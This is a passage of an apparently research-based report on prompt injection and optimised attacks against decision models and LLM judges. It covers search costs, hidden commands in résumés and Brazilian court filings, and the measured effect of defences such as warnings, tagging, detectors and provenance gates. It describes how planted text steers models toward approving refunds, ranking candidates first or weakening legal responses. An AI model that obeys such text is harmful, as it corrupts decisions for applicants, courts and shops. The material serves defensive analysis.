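The flips were also narrow. With the universal suffixes, the probability of "no" averaged between 0.36 and 0.55, depending on the dataset. A shop that acted only on probabilities of at least 0.80 would have sent most of these cases to staff. Rounding Jev's probabilities to two decimals did not stop the search.

### What a search costs

Price is not much of a barrier. Suppose each query contains 1,000 tokens:

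2,000 queries × 1,000 tokens = 2 million tokens

2 million tokens × $0.042 per million = $0.084

A full search on one claim costs about 8 cents. At FlipJev's success rate of 32%, an attacker would spend about 26 cents for each flipped decision, including the failed searches. The true figure is lower because a successful search stops early. A universal search with 50,000 queries of the same length costs $2.10, and the attacker can reuse the result without paying for another query.

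Liu and colleagues report similar actual costs, about 10 cents for a 2,000-query search on an email and $27 for the nine universal searches, or $3 each. At the speed they measured on emails, about 65,000 queries an hour, a universal search would take roughly 45 minutes. Their whole project cost about $136, including development runs. Jev's low price and short response time make it attractive for processing 100,000 claims a month, but they also reduce the cost and time of an attack.

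### Other searches against Jev

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve ways of editing a request, from changed letters to flawed arguments. For most of them, an LLM proposed 24 edits at a time and used Jev's answers to guide the next batch. On the same 465 question-method pairs, the LLM's first proposal flipped 13.1% of Jev's correct decisions and the full search flipped 43.2%. Some of that gain comes from having more attempts, since the first 24 queries flipped 29.0% before any feedback could shape a second batch.

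In this study, single attempts with planted commands succeeded about a quarter of the time, compared with zero in 10,240 in FlipJev. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Whether an email mentions a course is usually clear, while the questions in JevAdvBench come from support, moderation and similar work. The LLM also tailored its first proposal to the question, whereas FlipJev's injections were mostly stock texts. FlipJev's zero is therefore not a good estimate of the success rate against the refund endpoint, even for an attacker who never searches.

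Hu and colleagues also found that with a confidence gate at 0.80, 13.8% of attacked requests ended in a wrong automatic action, and 41.3% fell below the gate and would have gone to a person. Their attackers could argue about the substance of the case at length, and a flawed argument with no command in it flipped 77.2% of decisions. FlipJev was limited to 32 tokens, with no subject words, which may be why its flips stayed closer to the boundary. An argument about substance can also change which answer is correct, so Hu and colleagues used LLM reviewers to remove such cases, keeping 72% of the candidates. Their rates therefore depend on how well those reviewers judged.

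The texts that worked on Jev also flipped 34.0% to 51.7% of the correct decisions made by eight open typed decision models, with no further search. An attacker may therefore not need an account with the target's vendor.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *S1-EC*, moved all the searching to a practice stage. Their program attacked 50 practice tasks using Jev's scores and recorded which kinds of false evidence had worked. For each new task, an LLM then read the record and wrote one text without querying Jev about that task. On questions from DecisionRobust, this lowered the accuracy of Jev 1.14 from 89.0% to 18.5%. With only five practice tasks, the attack still lowered accuracy by 50.5 percentage points. The added texts make claims about the case, for example that earlier records are incomplete, so some may have changed which answer was correct.

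In the same study, Wang and colleagues ran FlipJev's method against Jev 1.14 on the DecisionRobust questions. Accuracy fell by 19.5 points, slightly less than the 22.0 points for ordinary injections. These figures are shares of all cases; as a share of the 89% that Jev first got right, the 19.5-point drop is 22%. FlipJev's short suffixes thus had some effect on a newer model, but they were no better than fixed texts on that set. Such comparisons vary a great deal with the set-up. In this study, Wu and Lim's template search made Jev choose wrongly in 95.7% of InjecAgent cases, whereas Wu and Lim had reported that an older version chose the attacker's action in 3.5% of cases.

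Search also works on photographs. In *VisualJevBench*, Zeng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a program that adjusted misleading captions, arrows, boxes and the angle of a picture based on Jev 1.14's answers. Attacks on individual images succeeded on up to 69.6% of the decisions Jev had first got right. Settings chosen on training images succeeded on 33.15% of decisions about new images. Some manipulations were only rotations or changes of perspective, which a customer could produce by tilting the camera.

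### Searches against LLM judges

Optimised attacks on LLM judges are older than typed decision models. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) surveys them, starting with work from 2024. One early attack, JudgeDeceiver, targets a judge that picks the best of several answers. The attacker uses an open model whose weights he holds and adjusts his text to raise the probability that the model will write the verdict he wants. This is again a score-guided search, but he reads the score inside the model.

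JudgeDeceiver succeeded in 89% to 99% of cases on four open models, while the best handwritten attack reached about 40%. Texts tuned on Llama-3-8B also worked on two commercial models of the time, with 88% success on Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% on GPT-4. Similarly, Raina and colleagues used a small open model in the same year to find phrases of a few words that raised the scores larger judges gave to almost any text.

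Both results concern models now several generations old. The later studies in the survey, from 2025, found lower and more uneven success rates. A genetic search by Maloyan and Namiot reached 73.8% on a small open model, Gemma 3 4B. Across all their attacks, the averages were 50% to 68% for open models and 27% to 44% for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In another group's benchmark, RobustJudge, the two strongest attacks each succeeded about 70% of the time on GPT-4o. One was a search in which a second LLM rewrites the text, and the other was a fixed combination of known tricks, so a search is not always stronger than a well-chosen fixed text. In the same benchmark, rewording the judge's prompt changed its resistance by up to 40 percentage points.

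There is less evidence on current models. Li and colleagues' search against GPT-6 Astra stopped after eight queries per request. Wang and colleagues' attack lowered the accuracy of Qwen-3.8-flash, a text-writing model, by only 4 points. None of these studies ran thousands of queries against a leading LLM judge of 2026, which is slower and more expensive to query. Such judges had low attack success rates in tests with fixed texts, but those rates may not hold against an attacker who sends as many queries as FlipJev.

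### Why a fixed test can report almost no risk

The FlipJev tests are not independent, since they reuse the same emails and ask four questions about each. If they were, no successes in 10,240 tests would put the true success rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence. Even then, the tests would only show how Jev responds to the kinds of text on the list, and an attacker can use any other text.

As a rough model, suppose that one in every 10,000 possible texts would flip the decision on a particular claim. A test with 50 fixed texts has a 0.5% chance of including one. An attacker who tries 2,000 texts at random has an 18% chance of finding one. An attacker who can see the scores has a higher chance, because he can spend later queries on variants of the texts that came closest.

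In FlipJev, every search on the nine datasets began with the same short text. That text flipped none of the 264 unseen documents when used unchanged, but the suffixes developed from it flipped 43%. A fixed test that included the original text would have recorded it as a complete success for Jev.

Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in defences for text-writing models. According to Liu and colleagues, Nasr's team bypassed 12 defences by adapting the attacks to each one, although the reported attack success rates for most of them had been near zero. Tests that search for attacks are also limited, because they can find only what their query budget allows. FlipJev's 32% is the rate after 2,000 queries, and another 2,000 would cost the attacker 8 cents.

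## Prompt injection found in real screening

The success rates in the last two sections come from researchers attacking test cases. There is less evidence about what people submit in practice, and most of it concerns documents, where an applicant or lawyer can hide text from human readers that software will still extract.

### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

The largest count comes from the recruiting platform hireEZ. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from which the company had removed names and contact details. Of these, 83,277 are from a service that matches applicants to jobs and date from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 are from applicant tracking systems, the databases where employers keep applications, and go back to July 2019.

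The main detector first runs a program that checks each PDF for type smaller than 4 points, text that nearly matches the background colour, and passages that leave almost no marks on the rendered page. This program flags roughly 2% of résumés. GPT-5 then receives only the flagged passages and classifies each as an attempt to manipulate screening or an accident, such as a leftover watermark.

As a cross-check, the researchers used a slower detector, in which a model used page images and the extracted text to identify text that a human reader could not see. They ran both detectors on 62,029 of the newer résumés and inspected samples by hand.

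| Flagged by | Résumés | Inspected | Real injections among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Main detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

On these figures, about 86% of the main detector's flags are correct. It flagged 2,030 résumés across the whole collection, made up of 1.19% of the newer set and 0.91% of the tracking-system set.

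Zhang and colleagues call the resulting 1% a conservative lower bound, but it could be too high as well as too low. If 86% of the flags are correct in both sets, the detector found about 1,750 real injections, or 0.9%. A sample of 100 unflagged résumés contained no injections, but up to 3% of unflagged résumés could still contain one. That would be about 1,800 missed injections among the 61,151, more than twice as many as the two detectors found. The true rate of hidden-text injection in the cross-checked group could therefore be between 1.2% and about 4%, and other kinds of injection aren't counted. Nobody outside the project can repeat the count, because privacy rules and contracts prevent hireEZ from releasing the résumés.

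The share of applicants with a flagged résumé differed only modestly between most groups. In the newer set, it was 1.26% for people with a master's degree and 1.07% for those with a bachelor's degree. The rate for people with doctorates was about half as high, but it is based on seven flagged résumés.

### More cases, but a smaller share

*Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), Duke University's account of the study, reports that the practice is accelerating and that the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. This increase is in the estimated count of injected résumés. Their share of all résumés fell over the same period, from around 1.5% to 1.0%. If both figures are right, hireEZ must have been receiving about ten times as many résumés by the end.

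In the longer-running tracking-system data, the share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and was back at 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall, though they have no direct evidence for either.

Few employers used LLMs to screen résumés in 2019, but applicants were already hiding text in their résumés, probably to satisfy keyword searches. Much of what the study counts as prompt injection therefore looks like an older trick, though language models now read the hidden text too.

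### Mostly keywords, few commands

The contents of the hidden passages support that reading. The passage contained no instruction in 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the newer set and 95.7% in the other. Applicants most often hid lists of skills. Others hid requirements copied from the job advertisement, descriptions of work experience, or certificates.

The remaining passages told the model what to do or what to conclude. The percentages imply that about 140 of the 2,030 flagged résumés contained such instructions, or one in 1,400 of all résumés. About 60% of these passages combined several known tricks, and 28% only asked for a favourable result. In a separate comparison, two general-purpose injection filters designed to spot commands caught only 5% and 7% of the résumés with hidden text. A third filter caught 87%, but it flagged almost every résumé, and fewer than 1% of its flags were correct.

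Zhang and colleagues found none of the strings of odd words that search programs produce. They may have missed some, because GPT-5 might classify a meaningless fragment as a file conversion error, and a suffix like those in FlipJev doesn't need to be hidden.

### What one added sentence does to a ranking

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text helps a candidate, using invented applicants. They gave an LLM judge an advertisement for an IT support job and ten résumés to rank. The résumés shared a template and differed mainly in years of experience. In some pools all ten candidates had five years, the minimum for the job; in others, half had five and half had ten.

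The researchers then added one sentence to a résumé, near the top or the bottom. The sentence was either general praise for the candidate or an instruction to the model to rank the candidate above everyone else, whatever the résumé contained. Neither version added a qualification. The researchers ran each condition for 100 rounds and counted a success when the résumé rose by at least one place.

| Candidate with the added sentence | Model | Praise: average places gained (success rate) | Order: average places gained (success rate) |
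|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 (86%) | 4.1 (85%) |
| One of ten equals | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 (7%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| More experienced half | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 (59%) | 2.0 (79%) |
| More experienced half | GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 (14%) | 1.0 (49%) |
| Less experienced half | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 (41%) | 6.5 (93%) |
| Less experienced half | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 (7%) | 2.6 (46%) |

The gain of 4.2 places is close to the maximum. The average position among ten is 5.5, so a résumé that always moved to first place would gain 4.5 places on average. The candidates were otherwise equal, and DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly always ranked the one with the added sentence at or near the top.

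Baxi and colleagues conclude that differences in quality weaken the effect, although a weaker candidate can "occasionally" outrank a stronger one. "Occasionally" is an understatement for injected orders to DeepSeek-V3.2. The five less experienced candidates have an average position of 8 at worst, when they fill the bottom half of the ranking. A gain of 6.5 positions therefore puts the injected résumé at 1.5 or better on average, ahead of nearly all the candidates with twice the experience.

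The advantage shrinks as more candidates inject prompts. In pools of equally qualified candidates, the injection's success rate on DeepSeek-V3.2 fell steadily and approached zero once about eight of the ten résumés contained the sentence. Real applicant pools probably have far fewer injected résumés. At hireEZ's rate of 1%, and if applicants act independently, about 10% of ten-person pools would contain at least one injected résumé and 0.4% would contain two or more.

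This saturation also depends on ranking, where one candidate can rise only if another falls. A decision API that evaluates each case separately has no such limit. At the refund endpoint, a thousand customers could use the same injected sentence without reducing one another's chances of a refund.

The effect sizes may not carry over to current systems. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, the experiment covered one job, and real résumés give a judge much more to compare. Baxi and colleagues also didn't test hidden lists of skills, the type that hireEZ's applicants used most.

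### Hidden commands in Brazilian court filings

The best-documented individual cases come from Brazilian courts. On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, Pará, fined two lawyers for prompt injection in the petition that opened a machine operator's claim against a farm for overtime and other pay. Bush and Gray, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, describe the fine as the first reported court sanction for prompt injection in litigation.

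A petition contained white text on a white background instructing any AI system that read it to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge the documents. The labour courts use an assistant called Galileu to analyse filings and draft decisions. It raised an alert and blocked the passage, according to O Dia's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem* (2026), which quotes the judgment. The court then changed the font colour and read the text.

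The fine was 10% of the amount claimed, or R$84,250 (about $16,500). Folhapress' *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026) reports that the judge found no concrete harm to the proceedings but held that the lawyers had breached their duties by inserting the command, whether or not it worked. The command may not have been useful, since the worker won by default after the farm failed to answer the claim, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*.

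The lawyers denied trying to manipulate the judge. According to O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*, they said they had aimed the text at AI tools the opposing lawyers might use. The wording fits that account because contesting a petition is the defendant's job, but the judge thought the text could also have affected a draft judgment. If the lawyers were telling the truth, Galileu's alert doesn't show whether the command would have worked on its intended target.

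Finding the text also did not establish who had put it there. The state bar suspended both lawyers for 30 days, but lifted one lawyer's suspension in late May after a technical check failed to confirm that she had touched the electronic file, according to Centrum.cz's *Advokátky schovaly do soudního spisu tajný příkaz pro soudní AI*.

More cases followed, and the Supreme Federal Court dealt with its first in September. Macia (2026) reports in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* that the lawyer admitted the tactic and that the reporting judge, Cristiano Zanin, denied using AI for his votes. If he did not use AI, the command had no model to influence when he prepared his vote.

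The Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for most non-constitutional matters, scanned nearly 6 million filings for hidden commands. Software flagged 116, and human reviewers confirmed 40, according to Veja's *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*. That is about one filing in 150,000, roughly a hundredth of the rate in hireEZ's résumés. Lawyers sign their filings and can lose their licences, which may explain part of the gap. The scan may also have missed some commands, and the court has not published an error rate for it.

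### Attempts and successes

Hidden text changes a decision only if the software extracts it and passes it to the model, the model's answer changes, and the change is large enough to cross a threshold or sway the person who reviews the answer. The hireEZ study shows only that the text was in the file. In Parauapebas, Galileu stopped the hidden text before the model could act on it. Baxi and colleagues show changed answers, but in an experiment rather than in real hiring.

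None of this evidence confirms that hidden text changed a real decision. Zhang and colleagues had no data on screening outcomes and chose not to test live systems, to avoid harming applicants. One of them, Neil Gong, told Duke that such attacks would have been "completely effective" a few years ago, but the study has no measurements to support this. His colleague Tianlong Chen said that people make all of hireEZ's final screening decisions.

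A direct test would screen each flagged résumé twice, with and without the hidden passage, and compare the results. An interview for a flagged applicant is only weak evidence that the passage worked, because the applicant might have got one anyway. Multiplying the 1% by a laboratory success rate can't replace the test either, because the laboratory attacks were mostly commands, forged verdicts and optimised phrases, while more than nine in ten of the hidden passages in résumés contained no instruction.

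The court cases have the opposite problem, because they became known only when somebody noticed the text. Correio Braziliense's *STJ abre investigação sobre fraude para manipular IA da corte* (2026) reports that in May the Superior Court of Justice said its system had neutralised the attempts found so far. That may be true, but a command that got past the safeguards would have left an ordinary-looking draft and no alert, so a list of blocked attempts can't show how often commands get through.

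Complaints are unlikely to reveal undetected prompt injections. In a lawsuit, the other side receives the petition and has a reason to examine it, but a rejected job applicant never sees the successful candidate's résumé. At the refund endpoint, only the customer who planted the text knows about it, and he has no reason to report it after getting his refund.

Peer review has the same weakness, because authors normally see only the reviews of their own papers. Zhang and colleagues mention that some authors used prompt injection to manipulate reviews in 2025, but describe reports of real incidents before their study as largely anecdotal.

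### Where self-promotion ends

Applicants write every line of a résumé to influence the reader, so an intent to influence is not enough to make a line a prompt injection. The two résumé studies use different criteria for what counts as one.

| Text in the résumé | Zhang and colleagues | Baxi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden list of skills the applicant really has | Injection | Outside their definition, if it adds qualifications |
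| Visible sentence of general praise | Not counted | Injection, if meant to influence the model |
| Visible order to the model | Not counted | Injection |
| Hidden order to the model | Injection | Injection |

Concealment is the easier test to apply. A recruiter cannot ask about a skill he can't see, so it seems fair to object to a hidden list even if every item is true. But hidden text is weak evidence of intent. Chen told Duke that some applicants may have used templates without knowing they contained hidden text. A technical note from the Minas Gerais courts, CIJMG (2026), instead treats prompt injection as inherently deliberate and as a form of procedural fraud. Intent should matter when deciding whom to punish, but the model receives the same words whether or not the applicant knew about them.

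Looking for hidden text doesn't help detect prompt injection in a message typed into a web form, because there is no page to hide text on. At the refund endpoint, the shop instead has to distinguish evidence about the vase, whether true or false, from text that tries to steer how the model judges the claim.

General praise falls somewhere in between. "Exceptionally well qualified" is an ordinary phrase in a cover letter, and an experienced recruiter would ignore it. But when DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked Baxi and colleagues' pools of equal candidates, a sentence of that kind moved the applicant up about four places. A scan for hidden text would not have flagged it.

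## Defending the content path

A scan for hidden text can't catch visible injections, so the shop needs several defences. Some apply to a claim before the model reads it, and others after the model has answered.

### Reducing a document to what a person would see

Hidden text is the easiest kind to remove, because the program that prepares a file can discard everything a human reader would not see. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes such a program for grant applications. It reads every layer of the file, including comments, metadata and revision history, and keeps only the visible text and the section structure. It deletes invisible characters, looks for phrases that resemble instructions to an evaluator, and lists what it finds in a report. It also stores a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the data) of the original and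 of the reduced version, so an auditor can later check what the model received.

This would stop many of the injections applicants actually use. Akdemir and Levy's *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* describes injections in real résumés on the job site Indeed. In every case they identified, the applicant had used very small white type.

The method's mistakes are usually harmless, such as deleting a leftover watermark. The method fails against anything visible, including a card with instructions that a customer photographs next to a broken vase.

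### Keeping outsiders' text in its own field

The shop's program builds the state, so the shop decides where the customer's words go. It can confine the whole message, including any forged fields, to one string, keep the order record in a separate field, and never paste customer text into the question.

Putting untrusted text in a separate field helps only if outsiders can't write to the trusted fields. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) planted four kinds of text in four places in résumés. They counted an attack as successful when an LLM judge raised the candidate by at least one grade on a three-grade scale. In six of the twelve model settings, the most effective place was the short fields for name, current job and location. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, 40.7% of attacks succeeded there, compared with 22.4% at the end of the résumé. At the refund endpoint, a customer's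 display name is a similar field, because the customer chooses it but the shop stores it in its own record.

Separating untrusted content from the developer's instructions does little on its own. Akdemir and Levy had LLM judges grade how well résumés met employers' criteria, with 0 meaning no evidence. They ran 1,200 experiments, one for each combination of ten injected texts, five OpenAI models and 24 set-ups, and counted an attack as successful if it significantly reduced the share of zeros. When the model was given no warning, attacks succeeded in 50% of experiments with the résumé in the developer's instructions, 52% with it in a user message and 54% with it in a tool result.

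### Marking text as untrusted

The developer can also tell the model which text came from outside. In Akdemir and Levy's experiments, putting tags around the résumé reduced the number of successful attacks from 27 of 50 (54%) to 24 (48%). The best set-up put the tagged résumé in a user message, with a warning directly before and after it that the candidate was trying to manipulate the evaluation. Attacks then succeeded in 2 of 50 experiments (4%), both with the smallest model. Attacks succeeded more often when the same warning was around a tool result (12%) or in the developer's instructions (16% to 18%).

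These percentages are shares of experiments, not of résumés, and each experiment covered 485 graded criteria. If about a third of the grades start at zero and the statistical correction covers all 1,200 experiments, the share of zeros must fall by roughly 11 percentage points before an attack counts as successful. Attacks may therefore still have smaller effects in a set-up with a 0% success rate. The warning's accusation also applies to honest candidates, and Akdemir and Levy leave its effect on overall grade quality to future work.

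#### Comments that contain no instruction

Warning a model about instructions in an outsider's text is of limited use when the text contains none. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) describes such an attack, called LEVER. The model receives the record of a case, followed by up to ten comments labelled as external. A comment may reinterpret a recorded fact, add a step of reasoning, suggest another reading of the question's criterion or argue that a different answer fits better. It must not add a fact, contradict the record, claim authority or tell the model what to answer.

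A writing model drafts the comments. A second model, without access to the correct answer, discards any that break the rules. The search then extends the comments that changed the target's probabilities most.

The ban on new facts keeps the correct answer the same, so every flip of a correct decision is an error. Many of the earlier success rates may include flips that were not errors.

LEVER flipped 75 of the 216 decisions that Jev 1.13 had got right, or 34.7%. This counts only flips that cleared the boundary by a set margin. An independent model found no violation in 65 of the 75. The flip rate was 65.7% on questions about long stories, where the model has to weigh many details, and 22.0% on yes/no questions about a short text. Judging a refund claim is probably more like answering the long-story questions. Five other typed decision models did worse than Jev, with flip rates of 47% to 67%.

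Wang, Chi and Jiang then tried four ways of marking the comments. They replayed the 75 successful attacks against each defence, then let LEVER search again on a subset with the defence in place.

| Defence | Replayed attacks blocked | Successes in a new search, without and with the defence | Correct answers on 300 clean items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 219 |
| Warning not to let comments change the answer | 41 of 75 | 20 and 14 of 59 | 220 |
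| Markers around each comment | 43 of 75 | 20 and 14 of 59 | 214 |
| A marker in place of every space | 37 of 75 | 21 and 16 of 60 | 215 |
| Task repeated after the comments | 31 of 75 | 21 and 13 of 59 | 219 |

The defences barely reduced accuracy, but once the attacker adapted, they stopped only a quarter to two fifths of otherwise successful attacks. They also transfer poorly to other models. The warning that blocked 41 of 75 attacks on Jev blocked 2 of 57 on strands-decider, a small open model.

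#### When caution backfires

In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two warnings on Jev 1.13, Jev 1.14, OpenAI's Decisions API and Microsoft Decision-1. They built 1,440 simple web pages, each with some figures, an outsider's comment and two to four buttons. The model had to click the correct result of a calculation. Every page came in three versions, in which the comment was neutral, stated a false result, or made a false claim about what the figures meant, such as that a displayed number was really negative.

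The models averaged 91.0% correct with the neutral comment. In 81.2% of tasks, at least one of the two false comments made the model choose the attacker's answer. False results worked better on hard calculations, and false evidence worked better on easy ones, where the models reliably computed the wrong answer from the wrong inputs.

One warning told the model to ignore all external information, and the other told it to weigh that information cautiously against the original records. The table shows how often the model chose the attacker's answer, as a share of all 1,440 tasks.

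| Model | False result: no warning / ignore / weigh | False evidence: no warning / ignore / weigh |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 62.4% / 7.7% / 43.8% | 60.7% / 12.4% / 66.7% |
| Jev 1.14 | 18.9% / 3.5% / 11.9% | 70.6% / 9.5% / 73.3% |
| Decisions API | 63.0% / 50.2% / 48.1% | 42.7% / 33.1% / 34.7% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 56.7% / 29.9% / 37.8% | 56.0% / 6.3% / 61.0% |

The cautious warning made false evidence more effective against three of the four models. On Jev 1.13, it stopped 19 of these attacks but caused 105 others to succeed. To weigh a claim about what the figures mean, a model has to include that claim in its calculation, which is what the attacker wants.

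Telling the model to ignore the comment worked much better, except on the Decisions API, but this is possible only when the comment is irrelevant. The refund endpoint can't ignore the customer's message, because it is often the main evidence that the vase broke. A sensible developer would choose the cautious wording there, which is the wording that backfired.

### Detectors

A detector reads the content before the decision model does and blocks or removes suspicious passages. In the hireEZ study, two general-purpose filters missed nearly all the hidden text, which seldom contained commands.

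Wang, Chi and Jiang tested a narrower defense. They asked Jev itself whether any comment reinterpreted the question's criterion, and discarded the comments if the answer was yes. This blocked 49 of the 75 replayed attacks and reduced successes in a new search from 21 to 8 of 60, better than any of the four markings. The check flagged 46 of 51 comments that reframed the criterion, but six of the eight remaining successes relied on other kinds of argument. They did not measure how many helpful comments the check would discard. At the refund endpoint, a customer who honestly explains why his case falls under the policy might trigger it.

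### Training and reasoning

Some developers train the model itself to separate instructions from data. Mu and colleagues took 10,000 ordinary examples of instructions with accompanying text, inserted an unrelated instruction at a random point in each text, and trained a model to identify the inserted instruction and not follow it. None of the examples involved résumés. They compared this training with a prompt rule that told the judge to reject any candidate who was trying to cheat.

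| Attack on the résumé judge | No defence | Prompt rule | Trained model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | 30.6% | 18.8% | 16.0% | 9.1% |
| Hidden fake experience | 41.1% | 21.0% | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Hidden keywords | 16.3% | 7.9% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| Forged job requirements | 80.9% | 80.7% | 54.6% | 41.1% |
| Honest candidates accepted | 46.2% | 33.7% | 35.9% | 26.8% |

The prompt rule did almost nothing against forged requirements on this model, but it cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o mini from 97.5% to 44.2%.

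The last row shows that the defenses also increase false rejections. Mu and colleagues report increases of 12.5 percentage points for the rule, 10.4 for training and 19.4 for both. These equal about 27%, 22% and 42% of the candidates whom the judge had accepted before. These candidates had put nothing manipulative in their résumés.

Those rejections may not all have been wrong. The judge's original acceptances are a weak standard, since three people with hiring experience agreed on only 25 of 61 candidates when asked for a simple match or no match. The choice of model matters even more than the defence. Without any attack, one model accepted 19.9% of the same candidates and another accepted 80.3%. An employer who adds either defence will probably still lose some good applicants.

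The shop can't train Jev this way because TypeSafe doesn't give customers the model's weights. The shop could instead let a text-writing model reason briefly before answering. GPT-6 Luna is available through both the Decisions API and an ordinary text interface, so Li, Wu and colleagues could compare the two interfaces on 48 of their tasks, with both kinds of false comment and the cautious warning.

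| Set-up | Correct on 96 attacked inputs |
|---|---|
| Decisions API | 38.5% |
| Text interface, no reasoning | 68.8% |
| Text interface, low reasoning effort | 95.8% |
| Text interface, high reasoning effort | 99.0% |

At low effort the model used about 28 reasoning tokens on average, and the mean response time rose from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds. Switching to the text interface without any reasoning accounts for 30 of the 57 percentage points recovered, and reasoning accounts for the other 27, though Li, Wu and colleagues credit the recovery to the small reasoning budget.

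Other tests also suggest that reasoning helps models resist prompt injection, but the results are less consistent. Attacks on Mu and colleagues' résumé judge succeeded about 95% of the time with GPT-5 mini at its minimal reasoning setting and about 20% at its high setting. In Akdemir and Levy's experiments, the reasoning model o4-mini had the lowest attack success rate, 0.8%, but o3-mini, which also reasons, had a higher rate (20.8%) than GPT-4.1 (9.6%), which does not.

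The extra 1.7 seconds would hardly matter to someone waiting for a refund. Reasoning may not help as much with refund claims, though, because a model can redo a sum to find that a comment is false, but it can't use calculation to check whether a vase broke in the post.

### Limits on queries and scores

Limiting how often someone can query the model makes a search slower. LEVER needed an average of 14.3 queries for each success and never more than 64, whereas most of FlipJev's successes came after the first 1,000 queries. A limit that stops FlipJev could therefore have no effect on LEVER.

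The shop can easily limit the number of claims per customer, but it can't stop an attacker from running a search through his own account with the vendor, where only the vendor sees the queries. The vendor could look for long series of nearly identical requests, but honest developers also send these when they test their questions, and an attacker can spread a search over several accounts.

Reducing the detail in the scores has a similar weakness. Jev already rounds its probabilities to two decimals (*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, 2026), and that did not stop FlipJev. Hiding the scores completely did not clearly help either, in a short search by Li, Huang and colleagues. The vendor can't withhold the scores from its customers without disabling their confidence gates, but the shop loses nothing by keeping them from the people who file claims.

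### Asking again without the outsider's text

An attacker can tailor his text to defeat any defence that reads it. Wang, Chi and Jiang's Provenance Gate avoids this by checking who wrote each entry. The shop's program labels every entry as authorised or unauthorised. An authorised source, such as a warehouse inspector, may change the facts of the case.

The gate compares two decisions. The model bases the first on everything in the state and the second on only the record and the authorised entries. The gate returns the second decision and, if the two differ, reports an attempt to change the outcome through outside text. A further question in the same query checks whether an authorised entry has altered the rule instead of the facts. If it has, or if the second decision lies exactly on a boundary, a person decides.

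The attacker's text never enters the query that produces the result, so its wording cannot change that result. This assumes that the labels are correct and that the model gives the same answer to the same input.

The gate blocked all 75 replayed attacks. The design guaranteed this result whatever the comments said, because the test used only cases that Jev got right without them. An operator could get the same protection by never showing the model unauthorised comments. The first query is useful mainly because it reveals the attempt. If the model is wrong about the record, the gate returns the wrong answer. The gate also ignores an outsider who points out a real mistake, unless an authorised person takes it up.

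The more informative test is whether the gate lets genuine updates through. In 18 constructed cases, it accepted every authorised change on Jev, but on the smallest model it wrongly held or escalated 45.5% of them.

A second query is cheap, adding $4.20 a month to Jev's charges for 100,000 claims of 1,000 tokens each. False alarms are a bigger nuisance, because Jev's answers vary slightly between identical calls. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) cites a test in which 4 of 510 answers changed on repetition, and *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a study based on political science data, found changes in 2.0% of 1,000 repeated comparisons. At those rates, the shop would see roughly 800 to 2,000 false reports of tampering a month.

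Correct labels are the harder condition to meet. The attack in *JevOut* (2026) inserts sentences into the record itself, where the gate treats them as trusted. In tests by Wang, Chi and Jiang, the attack flipped 125 of 221 correct decisions, although 99 of those flips relied on new facts and may have been legitimate.

The refund endpoint has this problem because the customer's message is part of the record. If the shop labels the message unauthorised, the model has to judge the claim from the order data, which doesn't show that the vase arrived broken. If the shop labels it authorised, the gate offers no protection against the customer. The shop could ask the customer to pick the type of damage from a fixed list and treat only that choice as authorised, but it would then lose the details that distinguish one claim from another. The gate works better where the outside text is optional, such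 as a supplier's product description or a third party's comment on the claim.

### The confidence gate

The last defence uses only the model's answer. In the earlier example, an injection made "approve" the leading answer at 0.453, but the confidence was only about 0.18, so a member of staff sees the claim. If the screen shows exactly the text the model received, the staff member can read the planted passage.

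The gate relies on wrong answers having low confidence, but even without an attacker, some have high confidence. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Jev checked claims against sources and was wrong about ten that it called certain. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested it on problems with known probabilities. In one set of 100, it always chose the most likely option but misjudged that option's probability by an average of 54 percentage points, usually overstating it. The shop should therefore set its threshold using its own past claims. The drift experiments in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) suggest that it should also recheck the threshold when conditions change.

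Attacks weaken the gate further. Wang, Chi and Jiang tested a gate that sent a person any yes/no answer scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and any other answer with confidence below 0.8. When they replayed LEVER's 75 successful attacks, the gate caught 48. When LEVER searched again with the gate in place, it succeeded on 13 of 60 cases, compared with 21 without the gate.

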